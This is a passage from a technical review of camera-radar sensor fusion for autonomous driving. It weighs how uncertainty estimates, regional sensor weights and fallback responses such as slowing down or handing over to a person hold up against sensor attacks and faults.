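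The method's training penalises streams for giving different class probabilities. This could make an altered stream more stable, but it could also hide genuine disagreement that a cross-sensor check for suppression needs. On MSRC, the method's uncertainty stayed close to its normal level when the attack hit only a few streams, and rose as the attack spread to more of them. Wang and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But accuracy fell from 99.52% on unaltered data to 89.05% with one stream attacked, so the steady uncertainty may also have hidden some new errors.

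They do not report results for dirt, blur or hardware faults. An estimator that has learned to ignore small disturbances could also be slow to discount a failing sensor. The fault simulator from Possenti and colleagues could help check this, because it applies faults at four severities and labels every frame with the kind of fault.

### Weights for parts of the scene

Regional weights, which vary across the scene, can stop a smear at the edge of the camera image from lowering the camera's weight for an obstacle in the centre. They do little harm after a genuine local fault, since the system keeps using the good part of the image. If the whole sensor fails, every region should lose weight, and the result is much the same as with a single weight. However, each regional estimate uses less data and may be noisier, and an attacker who can reach the region around the obstacle gains as much as with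 a single weight. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* recommends regional weights for lens distortions that affect only part of the view, but does not build or test them.

### Slowing down or declining to decide

A system can also slow down, hand over to a person or decline to answer when it loses confidence in a sensor. Unlike moving the weight, these responses do not require the system to know whether an attacker is responsible, or even which sensor is wrong. In the distance example, a car that acts on the nearer reading brakes in both columns of the table.

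The same rule would make the car brake unnecessarily if the obstacle were at 40 m and a fault made one sensor read 20 m. An attacker who can create one false nearby reading could also stop the car at will. Stopping in fast traffic is dangerous too. Under the illustrative rates, a car that slowed after every alarm would do so on 1,001 drives in a million, 1,000 of them without an attack.

The system could slow down only when a sensor looks uncertain and also disagrees with the others. If the sensors disagree in a tenth of the natural cases and in every harmful attack, the number of affected drives falls from 1,001 to 101 in a million, still including the attack.
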